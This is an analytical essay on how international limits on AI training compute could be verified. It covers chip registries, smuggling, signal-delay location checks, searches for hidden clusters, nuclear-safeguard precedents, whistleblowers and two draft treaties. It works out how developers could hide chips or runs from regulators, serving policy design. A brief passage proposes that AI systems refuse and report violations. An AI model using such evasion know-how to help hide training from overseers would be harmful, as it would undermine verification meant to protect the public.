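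A developer could also cheat by falsely reporting that it had scrapped chips. A developer with 100,000 chips might report that it threw away 5,000 failed chips during the year. If those chips still worked, they could reach the limit in 58 days. Shavit would have the authorities investigate if an owner lost many chips at once, but a few reported failures at a time would look normal. The regulator would have to collect the dead chips or watch the owner destroy them.

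A new registry would also have to include chips that companies sold before it existed. The regulator would need old sales records to trace these chips, and those records may not identify the current owner of a chip that has been resold once or twice.

### Small errors in a large stock

The stock of chips is so large that even a very accurate count could miss enough of them for a forbidden run. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction that the research group made in April to its estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. It had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from a category for other owners, and so had counted them twice. This added around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip may count as several.)

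Nobody was hiding these chips, and a registry with access to company records should be more accurate than an outside estimate. But the correction implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so even a small percentage is a large number of chips. The table applies the rates in the example above.

| Share of the stock missing | H100-equivalents | Possible compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
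| 5% | 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

The regulator could rule out a 90-day run at the limit from a count of the world's chips alone only if it lost track of no more than one H100-equivalent in about 6,000.

Counting chips is also getting harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If 1% of those chips went missing, in 90 days they could perform six times the computation the limit allows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a registry with a constant percentage error would lose track of more computing power every year.

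These figures are upper limits. Missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and a developer would have to bring them together or link them over a network to use them for a single run. A regulator concerned with one company could also compare the number of chips it bought with the number at its sites, which should leave a much smaller error than a worldwide count.

### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

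Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has given governments a practical test of chip tracking. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

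Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar figure, a median of 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. Because many were newer models, they were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or 3% of the world's stock. If all in one cluster, they could reach the limit in under 11 hours at the rates in the example.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

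The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET study, compares chip smuggling to an iceberg. A known 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 600,000 if half of the smuggling is undetected, or 3 million if 90% is.

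Other records also point to large leaks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities offered implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

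An inventory check can show how many chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the rates in the example. The difference does not prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

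Evading export controls differs from hiding chips from a regulator who enforces a compute limit, because selling restricted chips is legal within China and sellers can advertise them. If China and the United States both enforced a limit, that open market would probably disappear and fewer chips would be smuggled. But a government that wanted a secret cluster could buy chips through the same middlemen, and a registry based on Nvidia's sales records might still list those chips as being in Malaysia.

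Investigators also tend to find smuggled chips late. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Such discoveries help estimate how many chips have been smuggled, but 10,000 hidden chips would reach the limit in only 29 days. By the time an investigator found the chips, the developer might already have moved the finished model elsewhere. Shavit warns that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them undetectably.

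### Locating chips by signal delay

A regulator could notice missing chips sooner if each chip regularly proved where it was. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

distance from the server ≤ 100 km × t

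Suppose a company registers a chip as being in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore checks its location. Over fibre, a reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or 17 by a direct radio link. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

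Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle, and several servers' measurements narrow its location to where the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could cover the globe and that existing chips would need only a firmware update.

Cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, so the measured upper limit on distance is usually larger than the true distance. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, puts it at about 50 miles. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and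 Strategy, finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and recommends combining it with a central chip registry.

Either accuracy is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what export controls require. But to enforce a compute limit, the regulator has to know whether the chips are still in the declared building. A developer could move 10,000 chips to a secret hall across town, and they would all still appear to be in the right place.

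The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem. If the owner extracted the key, a small device in Johor could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by slight physical differences instead of a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

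The CSET study compared ping-based checks with alternatives including GPS, video inspections, inventory software and inspections by mail. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling rates, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

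Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds can use the tool to show where their chips are when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia had first offered it as optional software that customers install themselves. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, the tool estimates a chip's location from data about the chip's operation and the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

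Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it includes. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can produce, so the many H100s already in use cannot supply them. Nvidia's requirement also does not apply to chips from Google or Huawei.

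Congress may extend such checks to other manufacturers through the Chip Security Act, which legislators are negotiating as part of the annual defence bill. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism could be a location check or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before an expected visit.

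Even a universal requirement would cover only chips in the registry. If a registered chip stopped replying, the regulator would notice but might not know whether the owner had switched it off, scrapped it or smuggled it abroad. A correct reply does not show who is using the chip or what for, so a developer could rent properly located chips under another company's name.

### Searching for hidden sites

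A cluster that is missing from the registry still needs electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling can roughly double that, so 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts. Nearly all of this power leaves the building as heat. A regulator could look for new power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, for warm buildings in infrared images, and for unexplained demand in electricity companies' records.

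Outsiders can already assess large sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A hidden cluster for a training run of 10^25 FLOP could be much smaller than either.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their main verification methods. An image can show a building and its cooling equipment but not the chips inside. A load of 14 megawatts might belong to a factory or an ordinary data centre. A developer could make the cluster harder to find by putting it inside an industrial site that already uses a lot of power, generating its own electricity, or releasing the heat into a river.

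Splitting the cluster would make each part harder to see. For illustration, suppose a single site with 10,000 chips has a 50% chance of detection, while each of ten sites with 1,000 chips has a 5% chance. The chance that the regulator finds none of the ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so the developer is somewhat safer with ten sites than with one. Finding one of them would also remove only a tenth of the chips, and the other 9,000 could still perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. On the other hand, every extra site needs staff, equipment and a network connection, and an investigator who found one could follow these to the others.

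The sites could be much smaller still, with 16 chips each, as in Rahman's simulation of training over the internet. Sixteen H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and would fit in a small room. A site that size is unlikely to be found through satellite images or noticed by an electricity company.

This concealment would be expensive, since slow connections roughly tripled the cost in the simulation. If most of the extra money went on chips, the developer would have to keep about three times as many chips out of the registry. Distributed training therefore weakens searches for buildings much more than chip counts.

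### Why fewer hidden chips are enough each year

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If this continues, the compute needed after y years for a result that now takes 10^25 FLOP will be

C(y) = 10^25 / 6^y

The table shows how many chips a developer would have to hide to reach that result in 90 days, at the rates in the example.

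| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |

Ninety chips fit in 12 ordinary AI servers. Together the servers would draw roughly 125 kilowatts, so a developer could house them in an office building.

The registry would have to become more accurate at the same time. If each year the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, in line with recent sales, and the compute needed falls sixfold, the share of the stock that a developer must hide shrinks 15-fold. The regulator can now tolerate losing track of one H100-equivalent in about 6,000. After two years, it could tolerate losing track of only one in 1.4 million.

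Efficiency may not keep improving sixfold a year. Finding better algorithms takes compute, so an agreement that restricted AI research would probably slow the improvement. A secret project would also have to learn of the new methods, which companies often keep to themselves. But even at threefold a year, about 360 chips would be enough after two years.

Hidden chips also wear out, and the developer would have to replace them in secret, but they fail too slowly for this to solve the problem. If the developer hid 10,000 chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, 8,100 would be left after two years, 90 times as many as it would need by then.

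Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Two rival states may mainly want to keep each other from gaining a lead. A model trained on 90 hidden chips would match one that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, but by then the states' declared models might be far ahead. But if the purpose is to prevent a particular ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, the hidden model would be as dangerous as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is today.

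To keep that ability out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Runs that small also take far more inspections to find on registered chips, according to Shavit's figures.

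## Inspectors, staff and the lesson of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors had to deal with undeclared activity long before anyone proposed limits on training compute. Most states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. They declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency calls these checks safeguards.

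A declaration is correct if the state still has the declared material and has not diverted any of it to weapons. It is complete if the state has no other nuclear material or activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, inspections must verify both. Suppose a state declares 40 kilograms of enriched uranium, and inspectors find exactly that amount in the declared store. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state is enriching more uranium in a building it never mentioned.

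The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three things inspectors try to detect: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For AI, the counterparts are a false account of a declared run, a secret run on known chips, and a secret run on unknown chips. A proof of training, like weighing declared uranium, checks only what has been declared.

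### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, the IAEA could judge whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). In Iraq, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, much of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The programme went undetected for a decade, according to Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, in *Timeline Iraq*.

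The declared enriched uranium passed a routine inspection as late as November 1990. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it after that visit and make part of it into a bomb, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The inspectors correctly verified where the uranium was but could not have known what Iraq would do with it next.

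In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its whole nuclear programme and gave the IAEA broad rights to inspect it. Iraq's declarations that month still left out large amounts of material it had acquired or produced in secret. The first inspectors arrived in May and soon found most of the declared material, including fuel the Iraqis had buried under farmland during the bombing.

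The same team also found stripped buildings and burned records. Iraq said that another site, Tarmiya, was a transformer factory, but its electricity supply was far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. In June, a second team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days, and by then the discs were gone.

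Three days later, the inspectors turned up unannounced at another camp. While guards blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. In July, Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods and to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

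More accurate measurements of the declared fuel would not have revealed any of this, because the fuel would have been the same with or without a secret programme. The useful evidence came from aerial photographs, an implausible power supply and inspectors entering places Iraq had not declared.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed its right to look for undeclared material. But its existing agreements gave inspectors few tools to do so, according to an official document that the Acronym Institute reproduces. In 1997, the agency approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt alongside those agreements.

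The Protocol requires states to declare more, including their uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and certain nuclear waste that safeguards no longer cover. This gives inspectors more records to compare. If a mine produces more uranium than the state's plants receive, the state has to explain the difference.

Inspectors can also visit more places. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes a minimum of 24 hours' notice for "any location specified by the Agency", and two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities. Inspectors may take environmental samples, often by wiping a surface with a cloth. A laboratory checks the samples for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that ended before the inspectors arrived. Baute considers this one of the most effective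 tools in nuclear verification.

Even with these powers, the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance". Its strongest finding about a state, the "broader conclusion", includes a statement that the agency found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the agency was able to look. The Protocol also binds only states that accept it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, 134 states without nuclear weapons had ratified one by November 2022. Iran, however, had stopped applying its own in February 2021.

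The opposite danger is treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt, as happened with Iraq in 2003. By 7 March, inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear programme. They asked for more time but had to leave that month, before the American-led invasion. A large search afterwards found nothing that contradicted their findings.

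### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors can count AI chips and compare the total with a register, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. The UN brief also notes that only a few companies have large amounts of computing power.

But computation leaves no equivalent of uranium particles. A chip looks the same after three months of training a secret model as it does after three months of serving customers, and once the owner clears the memory and disks, an inspector may find nothing to examine. The chip logs in Shavit's proposal would create a record for inspectors to examine, but only on chips with the right firmware.

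Trained weights are also harder to control than uranium. Removing a kilogram of enriched uranium from a store leaves a kilogram less behind, but copying the 200 GB model from the opening case leaves the original intact, and the copy fits on a portable drive. By early 1994, the IAEA could report that no weapons-usable nuclear material remained in Iraq. No inspector could give the same assurance about a model, because another copy might always exist.

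Finally, the chips have many lawful uses. Undeclared highly enriched uranium is alarming in itself, but 10,000 undeclared chips could have been used to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather, and inspectors may never learn which. A compute agreement would therefore work better if failing to declare a large cluster were itself a violation, as failing to declare nuclear material is under nuclear agreements.

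Such a rule would also make short-notice inspections more useful. A developer could erase the chips' memory within 24 hours, but it would be hard to move 10,000 chips, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, in that time without attracting attention. Inspectors who already know about a site could therefore expect to find the chips there, but not necessarily evidence of how they had been used.

Inspectors would still need a reason to visit that site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), a draft design for monitoring known clusters, does not cover hidden data centres and calls the solutions to that problem "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". Much of the evidence that a hidden site exists would have to come from people.

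### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as human sources of evidence. All three could help with each of the four checks behind a negative claim, and none of them needs new technology.

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A secret run on a declared cluster would involve researchers, the managers who ordered it, and perhaps the staff who run the cluster. An undeclared cluster would also need builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people to handle contracts and payments. Technical checks are weakest against undeclared clusters, but these clusters also have the widest range of potential witnesses.

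A witness needs a safe way to report. A government hiding a violation might watch its engineers and tamper with their computers, so encrypted messages may not be enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier set up an office near the developer's and that relevant employees visit it regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something.

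During the visit, an employee could read the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their work. An engineer who spent the spring on a large training run might notice that the declaration does not mention it. She would not need to know the law, or even that the run was secret. To protect trade secrets, the developer could supply the text on a computer that both sides supervise, with the screen turned away from both sides' representatives. The Verifier would receive only a hash, which it would use to confirm that the employee saw the same declaration it did.

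Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, at 10 to 30% of the fines their information helped bring about. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. Under an international agreement, whistleblowers might also need asylum.

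### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately which projects used a cluster in May, then compare the answers with one another and with the declaration. The people involved could agree on a story beforehand, but they would have to keep it consistent under detailed questioning. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

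Inspectors also need to choose whom they interview. Until August 1995, Iraq usually offered the IAEA only a spokesperson for each technical area. That month Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. The prospect that he would reveal what he knew led Iraq to make new declarations, hand over large quantities of documents and give inspectors access to all the relevant staff. This produced information that four years of inspections had not uncovered.

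National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the cooperation of the state they are watching. International inspectorates usually lack these abilities, and Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. In an agreement between the United States and China, smaller states might trust the two to watch each other. But they could not easily check an accusation if the accuser refused to reveal its sources.

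Human sources can also be wrong. Baute warns that anyone can embellish or invent a story that nobody can verify. He thinks inspectors in Iraq could easily have resolved many of the claims defectors made between 1998 and 2002, when no inspections took place. Under a compute limit, a tip about a hidden cluster would be most useful if it gave inspectors a building to visit, where they could look for the chips.

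### Why the reliability of human sources is hard to measure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A simple model shows how much this matters. If n people know about a secret run and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, then

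P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the developer needs 300 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report is about 95%. It falls to 26% if the developer needs only 30 people, or if it needs 300 but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting.

Nobody knows the right value of p, and a developer would choose people for whom it is low. Their decisions are also not independent, since employees who share a patriotic motive or fear the same security service may all stay silent. Past cases cannot settle either question, because secrets that were never exposed are missing from the data. In Iraq, inspectors seized payrolls and organization charts that showed a large, well-funded programme that had stayed hidden for years.

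AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a secret training run. If AI systems do most of the engineering, the run might need only a few managers and the staff who maintain the building. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would also be potential witnesses.

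Circumventing the technical checks can require rare skills, which makes potential witnesses easier to identify. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. A Verifier could give most of these people a chance to report any request to tamper with chips.

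### The weakest check sets the odds

The earlier example of the four checks gave the search for unknown chips a 10% chance of success. Suppose that better chip tracking raises this to 40%:

| Check | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | 99% |
| Declared work is permitted | 95% |
| Known chips did nothing else | 80% |
| There are no unknown chips | 40% |

The lowest figure again limits the overall chance of detection. A developer that uses unknown chips has a 60% chance of escaping detection, however good the proofs of training are.

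Human sources can improve the last figure. Suppose whistleblowers have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster and intelligence agencies have a 25% chance. If all three methods fail independently, the chance of catching the developer is

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

or 69%. The improvement is smaller if the methods tend to fail together, for example because the secrecy that keeps employees quiet also keeps spies out. In the worst case, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would detect only clusters that chip tracking had already found, and the figure would stay at 40%.

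The rule assumes that the developer cares only about avoiding detection. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might accept a higher risk if the safest method of cheating were too expensive. A developer that cannot afford a second cluster may have to misuse its declared one, where it faces an 80% chance of detection.

Splitting a run between known and unknown chips, the exception mentioned earlier, helps the developer only if each half is much harder to detect than a full run. If the halves were no harder to detect, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 88%. If each half had only a 15% chance of detection, that chance would be about 28%, lower than the 40% for using unknown chips alone.

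### Two draft agreements

Two recent proposals divide this work differently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

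*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which rival powers slow AI development and later resume it under joint supervision. The plan would at first allow only inference on monitored chips and add verified training later. The table compares how the two proposals assign the main tasks.

| Task | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Checking known chips | Move chips to monitored facilities and check their use | Rival powers install monitoring devices in each other's data centres |
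| Finding unknown chips | Intelligence agencies and police, using supply records, power data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice | Tracking chips from the few factories that make them, and looking for data centres from space |
| Overseeing research | Ban dangerous research, and check with interviews and whistleblowers | Make research public |
| Discouraging a breach | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project | Each side places its newest computers where the other can reach them |

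Scher and colleagues rely more on human sources, partly because chip logs can't show whether somebody is developing a forbidden algorithm. Their low limit also makes hidden chips harder to rule out. At the rates used earlier, 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, and about 320 could reach it in 90 days. Four chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, so it would be almost impossible to enforce the 10^22 threshold against a determined state by counting chips.

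Their ban on research would partly make up for this by slowing the efficiency gains described earlier. Plan A would instead have research published, which makes it harder for a company to conceal a dangerous advance, but people working on a secret project could read the publications too.

The AI Futures Project does not consider the problem of secret projects solved. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, in a post the day after publication, that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remained substantially uncertain. He asked for research into early measures that would make secret projects less viable and into better limits on what a developer can gain by distilling a permitted model.

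Larsen also discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that the chips restricted under Plan A are "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly turn a large stock of chips to the work it had prevented. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan could mainly limit the number of chips instead, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. A cap on chips does not require checking what the chips are doing, so proofs of training would play little part.

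### Secrecy, sovereignty and concentration of power

Inspectors who can enter any building and question any engineer might learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive data inside secure checking facilities and limiting interviews to questions both sides have agreed on. The locations of data centres are less sensitive than weights or code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could have helped the other side choose targets. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and government policy could reduce the security risks of verification before states begin to negotiate.

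States also limit what nuclear inspectors can see. A U.S. Code provision on the Additional Protocol excludes research, personnel and financial data from inspections unless the Protocol requires them. An inspector looking for an undeclared training run would want to see all three, so an AI treaty would have to give inspectors more access than the United States gave the IAEA.

Sovereignty is a harder objection to answer. Iraq accepted inspections anywhere and at any time only after losing a war, and even then it blocked inspectors at the gates. No one could impose such terms on the United States or China. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the two would initially make up the governing council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. This might reassure both of them, but other countries would have to follow rules they had little power to change. Baker and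 colleagues mention a possible compromise on inspections, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

The power to monitor chips could also help a government control its own population or suppress competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, although they consider the risk smaller than on the current path. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that industry would bear costs, and that sensitive information might leak.

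Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The second safeguard becomes harder to keep as the limit falls. Checking for runs of 10^25 FLOP need not affect small companies and universities, but the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would cover anyone who trains a model for three months on a single eight-chip server.
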